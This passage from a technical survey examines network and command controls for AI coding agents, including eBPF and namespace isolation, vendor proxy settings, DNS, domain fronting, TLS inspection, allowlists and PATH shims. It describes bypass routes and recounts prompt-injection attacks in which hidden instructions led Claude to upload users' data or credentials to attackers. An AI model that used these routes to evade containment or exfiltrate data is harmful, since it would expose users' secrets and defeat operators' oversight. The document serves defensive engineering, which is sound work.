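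The last method uses eBPF, a kernel facility for running small programs. It attaches these programs to a control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. When a process in the group tries to connect or send data to an address, the kernel runs the attached program, which can block the attempt. The processes keep their ordinary network, but the kernel lets them contact only the proxy.

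### The comparison in *Stop Means Stop*

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) compared two of these methods with weaker ones while trying to solve a different problem. Agent frameworks often let a person approve or reject an action before it runs. Khan tested six frameworks, five of which had this feature. In all five, another action from the same step could take effect while the person was still deciding. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models.

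Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate process from which each tool must obtain permission before it acts. With the gate in place, none of 1,200 runs leaked an action. But the gate can stop only the actions that tools submit to it, and a developer may forget to connect a tool. Khan therefore compared several ways of making sure that actions reach the gate:

| Method | What enforces it | What it covers | What it misses |
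|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | Developers' discipline | Tools that use the wrapper | Any tool a developer forgot |
| Automated search of the source code | Best-effort analysis | Direct calls to known functions | Calls chosen at run time and code inside third-party libraries |
| Loopback-only namespace | Kernel routing | All network traffic from the confined process | Shared files, local communication and shared memory |
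| eBPF hooks on a control group | Kernel check on each system call | Connections and datagrams over IPv4 and IPv6 | Shared files, local communication and shared memory |

If a developer forgets to wrap a tool and the wrapper is the only control, the tool acts unchecked and nobody notices. Under either kernel method, the tool fails the first time it tries to connect, so the developer discovers the mistake.

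Khan ran integrations with five of the frameworks inside a loopback-only namespace where the gate was the only service they could reach. Each passed all its tests, and the kernel refused an external connection from a tool without the wrapper. For the eBPF method, Khan attached four hooks on Linux 6.8. The kernel allowed the connection to the gate and refused every attempt to reach another address.

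A further test covered channels that need no network. An unconfined tool could write a file, open a local socket and create shared memory. All three attempts failed under a seccomp filter, which limits the system calls a process may make.

These tests are good evidence that the mechanisms can work, but they don't estimate how often a program designed to bypass them would succeed. Khan used scripts instead of live models in the namespace tests, so the frameworks did not need to contact a model provider. A working agent usually does, and it may also need a package registry and a code-hosting service. An egress proxy can provide access to these services while the kernel still allows connections only to the proxy's address. The proxy must then make the harder decision about which destinations to permit.

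Khan recommends eBPF hooks where the kernel supports them, because they need no change to the network layout. Where complete network isolation is acceptable, Khan recommends a loopback-only namespace. Both need Linux, and Khan did not build or test equivalents for other operating systems.

### What current products put behind the proxy

A product can force all traffic from one set of processes through a proxy while other parts of the agent connect freely. The vendors' documentation describes quite different boundaries:

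| Product | Subject to the network control | Outside it or under separate settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | Built-in web tools, local MCP servers and hooks |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Processes started through the Bash tool | MCP servers and setup steps |
| Docker Sandboxes | Outgoing traffic from the virtual machine | Host services that the operator makes available |
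| Codex on a developer's machine | Commands and the processes they start | Built-in web search |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | The agent phase, offline by default | The earlier setup phase |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, a command's child processes stay inside it, so the install script in action 3 and the test code in action 4 must use the proxy or fail to connect. Other parts of Claude Code don't have to use the proxy. `WebFetch`, its built-in tool for reading web pages, follows separate permission rules, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit it. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at set points. A local MCP server that reads the issue in action 1 therefore connects to the hosting service without using the sandbox proxy.

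The gap can widen when a tool doesn't work inside the sandbox. On a Mac, `gh`, GitHub's command-line client, may fail to verify encrypted connections there. One fix Anthropic suggests is to exclude `gh` from the sandbox, so that it runs with the user's full access and no proxy. The pull request in action 6 would then not be subject to the network rules, which would still apply to the push in action 5.

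Sending all traffic through a proxy also does not guarantee that the proxy will block any of it. In Claude Code's most permissive mode, the built-in proxy refuses only hosts that the operator has expressly denied, unless the operator has locked the list of allowed hosts. Operators can also replace the built-in proxy with their own, using one port for web traffic and another for other connections. If they replace the proxy on only one port, a command can use either the built-in proxy or the replacement, and Claude Code's domain rules do not limit what it sends through the replacement.

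To cover the built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks as well, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox runtime. A remote MCP server would still make its own connections from wherever it runs.

GitHub turns on a firewall by default for Copilot's cloud agent, with an allowlist of common package registries and other software sources. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The firewall covers only processes started through the agent's Bash tool inside its GitHub Actions environment. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

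The exclusion of setup steps matters because teams often install a project's dependencies during setup. If those include the package from action 3, its install script runs outside the firewall. Codex's cloud version also separates setup from the agent phase. Its setup phase can use the network to install software, and OpenAI removes the configured secrets before the agent phase begins. This protects the secrets from the agent but not from an install script that runs during setup.

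Docker uses a wider sandbox, a virtual machine that contains the agent itself as well as the commands it runs. Docker's *Network policies* describes an earlier version, which sent web traffic through a proxy on the host and blocked all other TCP and UDP connections. The page warns that a strict allowlist could cut the agent off from its model provider, which shows that the harness's traffic also went through the proxy.

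By default, the earlier version's proxy allowed web traffic to any public destination and blocked private and local addresses. Its "allowlist mode" permitted everything except the listed destinations, the opposite of the term's usual meaning. Docker has since deprecated the commands for that version in favour of a new command-line tool. In the current version, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, a TCP connection goes through only if a rule matches its destination. Local rules do not carry over to Docker's cloud, according to its *Manage cloud network policy*, so an operator who moves an agent there has to write them again.

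On a developer's machine, Codex applies its network rules to commands and any processes they start. Web search has a separate setting. By default, Codex answers searches from OpenAI's cached index instead of fetching live pages, but it switches to live results when the user gives it full access. OpenAI restricts its own Codex users to the cached results.

OpenAI also distinguishes between MCP servers by where their connections start. When an agent runs in a customer's environment, connections for one type start there, so the customer's firewall can restrict them. Connections to remote MCP servers start from OpenAI's service and never cross the customer's network, so the customer's egress proxy cannot check them.

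### Name resolution

Before connecting to a named host, a program normally asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the host's numerical address. It sends the name to a resolver, which may forward the query to a server run by the domain's owner. The program can therefore send data to the owner in the name and receive data in the answer. If a sandbox blocks direct connections but lets programs look up any name, they can exchange small amounts of information with an outsider without opening a connection that the proxy could check.

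An operator can close this channel by giving the sandbox no DNS resolver. A program that uses a proxy can send it the hostname, and the proxy can check the name and then look up the address. E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, supports this arrangement for web traffic. Its service reads the hostname from the request or from the start of the encrypted connection, then connects to the domain itself.

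If an E2B customer lists a resolver, the firewall allows all traffic to that server. A public resolver therefore leaves a gap in the firewall, so E2B recommends that customers run their own. Docker instead gives each sandbox an internal resolver that enforces the network policy.

A packet filter sometimes has to make an exception for DNS. Seznam, a Czech internet company, documents a filter for agent containers that always permits traffic to the configured resolvers on port 53, the standard port for DNS. Some container systems place the resolver at a private address that the filter would otherwise block, so hostname lookups would fail without the exception. Restricting the exception to port 53 stops programs from reaching other services at the resolver's address, but it does not limit which names they can look up.

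DNS can also undermine a check on the destination. An allowed name may point to a machine on the organisation's internal network. In DNS rebinding, an attacker who owns a domain changes its DNS answer after the proxy has checked it, so the connection goes to a different address. Codex looks up each hostname in advance and blocks it if the lookup fails or returns a non-public address. OpenAI describes this as a partial defence, since complete protection would require the connection to use the address that passed the check.

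Claude Code's proxy has a narrower check. It refuses an allowed hostname that resolves only to local addresses, but accepts one that resolves to a private address on the organisation's network. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address the hostname resolved to. It still skips the check when it sends traffic through a corporate proxy, because that proxy does the lookup.

### UDP, local services and cloud metadata

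Most web traffic uses TCP, which sets up a connection before any data moves, so a proxy can decide at that point whether to allow the traffic. UDP sends separate packets, called datagrams, without setting up a connection. DNS often uses UDP, as does HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. Khan needed separate hooks for datagrams because a program can send one without first asking the kernel to connect.

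The products handle UDP differently. Claude Code's sandbox lets only TCP traffic out. Docker blocks UDP by default but has an experimental option that puts it under the network policy. Once its proxy is on, Codex allows UDP by default through SOCKS5, a proxy protocol that can carry it. An operator who assumes that a "network proxy" covers only web traffic could miss this.

Local services are harder to deal with, because a program can use one without sending any traffic to the network. A service that has its own network access and acts on requests can become a relay. The Docker daemon, which starts and manages containers, is a serious case. Anthropic warns that access to the daemon's Unix socket effectively gives a sandboxed command access to the host. Anderson's argument about exempt programs applies here, since any service that the sandbox can reach becomes part of the security mechanism.

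Other local services create smaller openings. Docker can forward the socket of an SSH agent, a program that holds a developer's login keys. Processes in the sandbox can then use the agent to sign requests but cannot read the keys. On a Mac, programs can control each other through messages called Apple Events. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these by default because a command could use them to start other applications outside the sandbox.

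Codex blocks Unix sockets unless the operator lists them. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional seccomp filter to block them, so a user who installs only the required packages forces network traffic through the proxy but leaves Unix sockets open. In Linux environments inside Windows, this gap lets a command use a Unix socket to start a Windows program that runs outside the sandbox.

Cloud providers usually also offer a local metadata service at a special address, often 169.254.169.254, that gives programs on the machine details about it and sometimes temporary credentials. A request to this address does not go to the public internet, so a rule about internet domains may not cover it. Claude Code, Codex and Docker's earlier version all block such addresses by default in at least some cases.

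Docker's earlier version skipped its address check for hosts that the operator had expressly allowed, so an allowed name that resolved to a local address would have passed. Claude Code applies its local-address check to hostnames but not to numerical addresses. For those, it relies on the list of allowed destinations and the permission mode, so an operator who allows all destinations may also allow access to the metadata service.

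### Processes outside the boundary

A sandboxed command can also cause code to run outside the sandbox later. It might change a shell start-up file, which runs when the developer next opens a terminal, or add a hook to the harness's settings. The new process would start outside the namespace and could connect without going through the proxy. Network isolation therefore depends on file restrictions too. Claude Code's sandbox denies writes to its own settings and to shell start-up files in the project, but an operator can turn off all file restrictions while leaving network isolation on. Anthropic advises doing this only for work that the operator trusts not to widen its own access.

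Remote services can do the same thing without any change to local files. After the push in action 5, the hosting service may automatically build and test the new code on its own machines. The developer's proxy checked the connection that delivered the code, but only the hosting service's network rules apply to connections the code makes during the build.

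## Egress proxies: what can be read in the traffic

An egress proxy can base its decisions only on the information it can read. Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, and a proxy that relays this traffic without decrypting it learns little more than the destination.

Suppose that the tests in action 4 fail and the agent attaches the 40-kilobyte log to the issue. A command uploads the file to the hosting service's programming interface, at the invented name `api.codehost.example`. The proxy can examine this upload at several depths:

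| Depth | What the proxy receives | What a rule can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | `203.0.113.20`, port 443, and the size and timing of the traffic | Address ranges, ports, volume | Which of the websites at that address the command wants |
| Hostname | `api.codehost.example` | Domains | The operation, the account and the content |
| Full request, after TLS termination | `POST /repos/acme/billing/issues/212/attachments`, the headers, the token and the log | Path, method, headers, text in the body | Anything the sender has encoded or encrypted |
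| Meaning | Nothing | Nothing | Whether the developer wanted the upload, and whether the log contains customer data |

### Addresses and hostnames

Every packet carries a readable destination address and port, because the network needs them for delivery. Rules based on addresses are coarse, though, because many websites sit behind a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose shared servers answer requests for its customers' sites. Vercel, a cloud company that hosts sandboxes for agents, points out that a handful of addresses serve thousands of domains. A rule that allows one site's address also allows the other sites at that address.

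A proxy can read the hostname in two places. A program that uses the proxy names the host in its `CONNECT` request, before encryption starts. The name usually appears again in the ClientHello, the first message of the TLS handshake, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). This field lets a server with many sites choose the right certificate, and ordinary TLS does not encrypt it.

A firewall that reads the SNI field works with programs that don't support proxies. It can also handle encrypted connections that aren't web traffic, such as those to Redis and Postgres databases, which is why Vercel chose this design. It needs a TLS handshake, so Vercel's firewall cannot filter unencrypted HTTP by domain, and operators have to allow that traffic by address range.

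Operators can misread a test of such a firewall. On E2B's service, a TCP connection from the sandbox can appear to succeed even when the firewall blocks the destination and no packets reach it. E2B advises checking for a response from the destination itself, such as an HTTP status code.

### When the hostname does not identify the service

The client supplies the hostname in both the `CONNECT` request and the handshake, and it need not be the name of the service that answers. MITRE's *Proxy* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes the best-known case, domain fronting. An HTTPS request also names its site in the Host header, which is encrypted. If the handshake names a permitted site on a CDN and the Host header names another site on the same CDN, the CDN may deliver the request to the second site. A proxy that reads only the handshake would record a connection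 to the permitted site.

Google and Amazon disabled domain fronting on their networks in 2018, but *Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting* (2023) tested 30 CDNs and found that 22 still allowed it, including Fastly and Akamai. Some may have blocked it since. The operator of an egress proxy can't control this, because it depends on the CDN behind each allowlisted domain. Anthropic and Docker warn that fronting may get past their hostname checks.

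A proxy that decrypts the request can compare the domain in the TLS SNI field with the one in the HTTP Host header and refuse a mismatch. It should also refuse handshakes with an empty SNI field, since MITRE describes a variant of domain fronting that leaves the field blank. These checks don't catch an arrangement Wei described in 2021, in which every visible name belongs to an allowed domain but the CDN fetches the content from a blocked one.

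### Encrypted Client Hello

A newer standard, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), hides the SNI field by letting the client encrypt its ClientHello. The internet's main standards body published it in March 2026. The provider that hosts a site publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS. The client uses that key to encrypt a ClientHello containing the site's real name, then places it inside an outer ClientHello whose SNI field carries a public name, typically the provider's. If the provider's server can decrypt the inner message, it uses that message for the handshake. Otherwise, it completes the handshake with the outer message. The client cannot send application data over that connection, but it can retry with a current key.

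A firewall that reads SNI then receives only the public name. If the operator allows that name, the firewall lets through every site that shares it, and if the operator blocks it, legitimate connections fail. The server's address is still visible, and so are DNS lookups unless the client encrypts them too. A `CONNECT` request still contains a hostname, but the proxy can't compare it with the one in the inner handshake.

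Blocking every connection that carries the new field would break ordinary software. Clients that have no key for a site can send a dummy version of the field, which makes real use harder to single out. It is better to stop clients from using the feature. Rescorla and colleagues mention that an organisation can disable the feature by policy, provided its software honours the policy. A sandbox with no DNS resolver also removes the usual source of keys, but a program may come with a key built in.

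A proxy that terminates TLS starts its own handshake with the server. If the proxy doesn't support Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), it ignores the encrypted field in the client's handshake. The client can then retry without ECH if it accepts the proxy's certificate as valid for the public name. Otherwise, the connection fails.

### TLS termination and its costs

To read the whole request, a proxy has to stand in for the real service:

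1. The client starts a handshake for `api.codehost.example`. The proxy answers with a certificate for that name, signed by the proxy's own certificate authority.
2. The client checks the signature against the authorities it trusts. The check succeeds only if the operator has installed the proxy's authority inside the sandbox.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and applies its rules.
4. If the rules permit the request, the proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real service, encrypts the request again and sends it on.

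Whoever holds the authority's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority, so the key has to stay outside the sandbox. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a separate authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key would work against only one. The proxy also handles every token and document in readable form, so a flaw in it exposes far more than a flaw in a simple relay would.

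Some clients refuse the substitute certificate. A program with certificate pinning accepts only a particular certificate or authority for a service, even if the operator has installed others. Other programs use their own list of trusted authorities. In Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac, `gh` can fail with certificate errors, and other tools written in Go, such as `gcloud` and `terraform`, may fail the same way. Anthropic offers a setting that lets operators who run a TLS-terminating proxy there keep these tools in the sandbox, but it weakens the network isolation.

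An operator can also exempt hosts from decryption. Docker's earlier version terminated TLS by default but had a bypass mode for clients with pinned certificates. In that mode the proxy still enforced the domain and port, but it could not read the request or detect fronting. Exempting a large shared site such as `github.com` therefore loses most of the benefit of decryption on the kind of site where an operator is likely to need it most.

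A proxy can decrypt traffic without checking its contents. Docker's earlier proxy decrypted most connections, but its policy rules checked only hosts and addresses. Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its proxy terminate TLS so it can insert credentials, and Anthropic states that this adds no content filtering. Operators who want to inspect requests have to supply their own proxy.

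Other products decrypt only where a rule needs it. Vercel's firewall passes ordinary allowed connections through untouched and terminates TLS only for domains whose rules change, forward or answer requests. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced TLS interception and allow and deny lists for each sandbox. Selective decryption keeps more traffic private and breaks fewer clients, but the firewall has to trust the hostname for any domain it doesn't decrypt.

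### Reading the body

A proxy that terminates TLS can search an uploaded log for text that looks like a password or a customer record. This catches accidents, such as a test that prints a token. It fails if the sender encodes the text, because the same data then appears as different characters. The proxy can undo common encodings, but a program can combine several or use one of its own. If the sender encrypts the data with a key that the proxy lacks, the proxy can't search it. A rule that blocks every request body the proxy can't read would also block images and compressed files.

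Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an upload of this kind in an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, safeguards that rely on the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect.

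Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would work here, meaning a network control that blocks the upload whatever its purpose and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach. An allowlist would block the upload without reading the body, but its main weakness is that it would not do so if the outside address were on the list.

### Permitted hosts that accept uploads from anyone

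A domain allowlist works well if everything at a permitted host belongs to a party that the operator trusts with the data. But many of the hosts a coding agent needs, such as code hosts, package registries and model providers, serve multiple customers at the same address, and an outsider can become one of them. A request that sends the developer's files to the outsider's account then has the same hostname as a legitimate request.

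In October 2025, Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with Anthropic's own API. He tested the feature that lets Claude's chat product run code, whose default network setting, "Package managers only", also permitted `api.anthropic.com`. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, his account of the test, describes a document with hidden instructions that led Claude to save a user's previous conversation to a file and upload it. The file went to the attacker's Anthropic account, not the user's, because the request contained the attacker's credential. According to Anthropic's documentation at the time, a single file could be up to 30 megabytes.

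The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time because the instructions looked suspicious, until Rehberger changed them. The network control would have permitted the upload every time. Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and the report was closed within an hour as out of scope. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed a process error.

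*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security company PromptArmor showed the same weakness in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, in January 2026. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with its own allowlist, and it needs Anthropic's API to work. Anthropic later described a third party's report of such an attack, in which a malicious file in the user's workspace contained both the instructions and the attacker's API key. The attack did not break out of the virtual machine, and the proxy applied its rule correctly, but the files were still exfiltrated.

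Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts and reads traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy, like firewall rules kept there, is presumably exposed to any program that gains full control of the virtual machine.

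Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than a destination filter. InfoQ (2026) likewise says that an entry gives access to every function reachable through the domain. Rehberger suspected that other hosts on the default list could be used in the same way but did not test them.

The evidence about code hosts and package registries is weaker and mostly consists of warnings. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) notes that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and that an attacker could lead an agent to publish private data there. An agent could also upload files to a public repository on GitHub. Anthropic and Docker give similar warnings about `github.com`. None of these pages reports a test, but the warnings are credible because they involve ordinary, documented features.

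The default lists contain many such hosts. The registries on GitHub's list for Copilot serve a dozen programming languages, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset for the cloud version of Codex that contains common domains for downloading dependencies. In the example task, action 3 needs a registry and action 5 needs a code host, so an operator can't leave either kind of host off the list.

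Logs don't help much afterwards. Docker's earlier version recorded the host, the matching rule, the time of the latest request and the number of requests. A stolen file sent to a permitted registry would add one to a count that normal installations had already increased.

### Writing the allowlist

PromptArmor suggests asking of each domain whether an attacker could register a resource under it, submit content to it with their own credential, or receive content at a location they control. Wildcard entries are especially risky by this test. An operator may add `*.amazonaws.com` to reach one storage area, but the entry also covers storage that any other Amazon customer creates.

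Similar entries can also have different effects in different products. In GitHub's firewall, a domain entry covers all its subdomains. In Docker's earlier version, `example.com` matched only that name, and `*.example.com` matched the subdomains but not `example.com` itself. In Claude Code's list, an entry without a port opens every port on the host.

Products also resolve conflicts between rules differently. In E2B, an allow rule overrides a deny rule, whereas in Vercel's firewall a denied address range overrides an allowed domain. In Docker's earlier version, the more specific domain pattern took precedence. An operator who copies a list from one product to another could therefore open a route that the old product blocked.

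The list can also change during a task. In Vercel's example, the sandbox has full internet access while it installs software and fetches input data, can reach only a model service while the agent does its untrusted work, and can reach only one storage host while it uploads the results. However, the data arrives after the packages are installed and while the network is still fully open, so an install script that left a process running could send the data anywhere. Narrowing the list to the storage host before fetching the data would be safer.

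### Narrower rules and what they cost

An operator who must allow a shared host can limit what the agent does there. The options differ in whether they require decrypting traffic and in what they still let out.

**Path and method rules.** GitHub's firewall accepts entries that limit traffic to a path, such as one project's folder on a package server. According to Vercel's announcement, its rules can match a request's path, method, query string or headers. A matching rule does not block the request by default. To block it, the operator has to add a direct response, which refuses the request without contacting the destination. *httpjail*, an experimental tool by Ammar Bandukwala of the software company Coder, applies a JavaScript expression or a custom program to each request and generates its own certificate to read HTTPS, according to Willison.

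Codex can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods meant for reading. On a developer's machine, this is its limited mode. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that this mode turns off the SOCKS5 protocol because the proxy can't tell whether an encrypted tunnel is used only for reading. HTTPS also encrypts the method, so the proxy has to terminate TLS to read it or refuse the request.

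A rule that blocks POST requests would stop the log upload, but it would also stop the wanted pull request in action 6 and some harmless reads, since Git uses POST to download code over HTTPS. GET requests can also send data in the URL, and PromptArmor warns that some online forms accept answers this way. Path rules can't separate accounts when the path doesn't identify the account. In the attacks on Anthropic's interface, a legitimate upload and an upload of stolen data would have used the same path and method, and only the credential differed.

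**Read-only mirrors.** The operator can run an internal server that holds copies of packages from the public registry and accepts no uploads from the sandbox. If the allowlist contains the mirror but not the registry, the agent can install packages but cannot publish them. The egress proxy does not need to decrypt traffic to enforce this. The operator has to maintain the mirror, and agents may have to wait for new packages. If the mirror fetches missing packages on demand, an agent can still send out small amounts of data in the names it requests, because the mirror passes those names to the public registry. Limiting the mirror to packages that someone has already approved prevents this but takes more work.

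A proxy can count bytes without reading them, so it can cap uploads even on connections it cannot decrypt. A cap makes it harder to take a whole database or a large codebase, but it doesn't stop the theft of a password or access token, which fits in a single short request. The cap is also hard to set, because a legitimate upload may be larger than the most valuable secret on the machine.

The proxy can require every request to a shared host to use the operator's own account, as Anthropic's fix does for Cowork. Rehberger had recommended a similar rule for the chat product, under which the sandbox would communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Of the measures here, this one addresses the demonstrated attacks most directly, because it checks whose account a request uses, which is what distinguished those attacks from normal use. The proxy must decrypt the traffic and have a rule for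 how each service transmits its credentials. The agent can still publish data through the operator's account, for example in a public repository, so the account needs narrow permissions and ideally should not be able to publish anything.

**Approval of new hosts.** When a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to reach a host that is not on the list, the user can allow the host for the session or permanently. This suits work where the hosts can't all be predicted, but the approval covers every request to that host, not only the one that triggered the prompt. People also stop reading these prompts carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts of all kinds. Its sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, though Anthropic does not report whether users consider the remaining ones more carefully.

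In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model approves network access instead of the user. Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, and the model reviews the list together with the command. Its approval is narrower than the user's because it lasts only while that command runs. This limits how long a mistaken approval stays in force, but the model can also make mistakes. Neither the user's approval nor the model's would have stopped the uploads to Anthropic's API, because that host was allowed from the start.

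## PATH interceptors: checking shell commands by name

A PATH interceptor, also called a shim, runs in place of the real command and receives its arguments as plain text. An egress proxy can check a command's traffic only after the command has started and, usually, encrypted what it sends. In action 6, a shim for the command-line client would receive the pull request's title without decrypting anything. The way a shell finds programs allows the shim to run first, but it also causes most of the shim's gaps.

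### How a shell finds a program

Suppose that the agent runs `rm -rf build` to clear out old files before the tests in action 4. The harness passes the line to a shell, which splits it into words and has to work out what `rm` refers to. GNU's *3.7.2 Command Search and Execution* gives the order that Bash, a widely used shell, follows:

1. A function with that name, if someone has defined one.
2. A built-in, which is a command that the shell carries out itself, such as `cd`.
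3. A location that the shell remembers from an earlier search.
4. The directories listed in the `PATH` variable, in order. The shell takes the first executable file with the right name.

If the name contains a slash, the shell treats it as the path to a file and skips the search.

Aliases come earlier still, because the shell replaces them with other text as it reads the line. According to GNU's *6.6 Aliases*, a non-interactive shell doesn't do this unless an option is set. Harnesses usually run commands in non-interactive shells, so an alias that protects a developer at the terminal may do nothing when the agent runs the same command. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard*, which documents a command checker for ten coding agents, offers an alias as one way to route Git through the checker. An operator who uses the alias should test it from inside the agent.

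Once the shell has found a file, it creates a process and uses the `execve` system call to ask the kernel to run the file there. According to *EXECVE(2)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, the call takes a file, a list of arguments and an environment, and the new program replaces whatever the process was running. The process keeps its working directory and, by default, its open files. The kernel does not search `PATH` for the command.

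Programs other than shells can also search `PATH`. The Open Group's *environ, execl, execv, execle, execve, execlp, execvp*, part of the Unix standard, specifies that some library functions look up a bare name in `PATH` but use a name with a slash as given. A build tool that starts `git` by name with one of these functions therefore runs a `git` shim even without a shell.

An operator installs a shim by putting it in a directory at the front of `PATH`. The shim works only while that setting is in effect, so it can't strictly block a command.

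### One call through a shim

Aperion, which publishes an open-source guardrail for coding agents, generates its shims from a short script. Without the comments and error handling, the one for `rm` comes down to this:

```
#!/bin/sh
aperion-shield --check-cmd -- "rm" "$@" || exit $?
exec "/bin/rm" "$@"
```

The symbol `"$@"` stands for the arguments as the shim received them. The agent's call then goes as follows:

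1. The shell finds no function or built-in called `rm`, searches `PATH`, and finds the shim in the first directory.
2. The kernel starts the shim with the arguments `-rf` and `build`. The shim inherits the shell's environment and working directory.
3. The shim runs the checker, which compares the name and arguments with its rules.
4. If the checker exits with status 0, the shim calls `exec`, and the real `rm` replaces it in the same process. The harness receives the output and exit status of `rm` as though the shim had never been there.
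5. If the checker exits with any other status, the shim stops with that status. The checker has already printed an explanation, which the harness normally adds to the model's input.

The shim has to call the real program by its full path. If it called plain `rm`, the PATH search would find the shim again, and it would call itself forever. Aperion's installer looks up the real path once and writes it into the script. The full script also runs the real command unchecked if the checker isn't installed.

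By step 2, the shell has filled in variables and wildcards, so the shim receives the actual file names. It can also resolve a relative path such as `build`, because it has the working directory. It doesn't receive the developer's request, and it can't link the command to a tool call or session unless the harness puts an identifier in the environment.

A shim can also make a command safer instead of refusing it. omamori, a macOS tool that combines shims with harness hooks, moves a directory to the Trash when an agent tries to delete it recursively. It also runs `git stash` before a hard reset in Git to set uncommitted changes aside. With its optional context rules, omamori only logs the deletion of build output that can be regenerated, but refuses to delete `src/`. Substituting a safer action lets the agent continue and the developer recover the work, but it may mislead the agent, for instance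 if files go to the Trash when the agent was trying to free disk space.

### Which names and which callers

Shims cover only the commands that someone listed. Aperion's installer covers ten by default: three cloud clients, two Kubernetes tools, Terraform, three database clients and `rm`. omamori covers `rm`, `git`, `chmod`, `find` and `rsync`. Only `rm` is on both lists, so Aperion's default shims don't check a force push and omamori's don't check a command that destroys cloud infrastructure.

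Covering one kind of effect can take several rules. For file deletion, omamori has separate rules for `rm`, `find`, `git clean` and eight `rsync` options.

The alternative is to list what is permitted. In solomonneas.dev's *Sandbox Shims*, a guide by an individual developer, the Git shim permits seven subcommands for inspecting a repository and refuses all others. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice on defaults, but it relies on the author knowing everything a permitted subcommand can do. The Git shim checks only the first argument, so permitting the subcommand that lists branches also permits using it to delete them. The guide's template for `npm` refuses installs but permits a subcommand that can download and run a package.

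Developers use `rm` too, and few would accept a tool that interfered with their own terminal. omamori therefore applies its rules only when an environment variable marks the caller as an agent. Claude Code sets `CLAUDECODE=1` for the commands it runs, and the operator can set `AI_GUARD=1` for a tool that omamori doesn't recognise. When a developer types the same command, the shim finds no marker and runs the real program.

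Child processes normally inherit the marker, so the rules also apply to scripts that the agent starts. But some software starts processes with a fresh environment, and a job that the agent hands to a scheduler gets the scheduler's environment. In both cases the marker is missing, so omamori would treat the call as the developer's. The solomonneas.dev guide recommends launching agents with a minimal environment to keep secrets out. An operator who did that with a tool that depends on `AI_GUARD` would have to add the variable back.

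The guide needs no marker because it puts the shim directory only in the agent's `PATH`. Interception depends on the order of the directories in `PATH`, which ordinary work can change. For example, activating a Python virtual environment puts the environment's directory first, so its `pip` would run instead of a `pip` shim in action 3. omamori has a command that verifies the order, and solomonneas.dev suggests checking which file each name leads to from inside the agent's environment. Claude Code's Manual mode, in which the user approves most actions, asks before running a command that sets `PATH`. A more serious problem is that an agent that can write to one of the directories could alter the interceptor.

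### Checking the whole command line

A control can examine everything the shell is about to do, instead of only commands with particular names. It can replace the shell, run inside it, or read the command line before any shell starts.

Rampart, a policy tool for agents, replaces the shell. Its `wrap` command starts the harness with the `SHELL` variable pointing to a small script. If the harness uses that variable to choose its shell, it runs the script and passes it the whole command line. The script sends the line to a policy server on the same machine, then either passes it to the real shell or exits with status 126.

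Rampart's documentation contradicts itself about harnesses that ignore the variable. It lists shells started from fixed paths such as `/bin/bash` as covered, because Rampart also puts wrappers named `bash`, `zsh` and `sh` in a temporary directory. But its troubleshooting section advises users to choose a different method if their agent hardcodes a shell's path. The lookup rules support this advice, since a name with a slash skips the search that would find the wrappers. The documentation's list of uncovered cases also supports it, because it includes the standard Python and Node.js functions for running a command line, which normally start a shell from a fixed path.

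Another method is a preloaded library, which Rampart claims covers all system calls. That claim is probably too strong, because preloaded libraries usually work by replacing functions in the system's standard library. They miss programs that contain their own copies of those functions or make system calls directly.

A lighter alternative is a Bash trap, which runs chosen code before each simple command. With an extra shell option set, that code can make the shell skip the command. A trap covers built-ins, but it applies only within one shell, and commands in that shell can remove it.

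OpenAI has experimented with changing the shell. *codex shell tool mcp* describes a patched Bash that pauses before each `execve` call and asks a server whether to proceed. *shell escalation* documents a similar patch for zsh in Codex's source code and gives the server three possible answers: run the command in the sandbox, run it outside, or refuse it. The shell has already located the program by then, so calling it by its full path does not avoid the check. The patched shell does not check any further programs that the program itself starts, but a kernel check on `execve` would.

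A harness hook checks a command before any shell starts. The harness passes the proposed command to a separate program and runs the command only if that program doesn't block it. The table shows which commands reach each kind of control. "Yes" means only that the control receives the command; its rules may still fail to recognise it.

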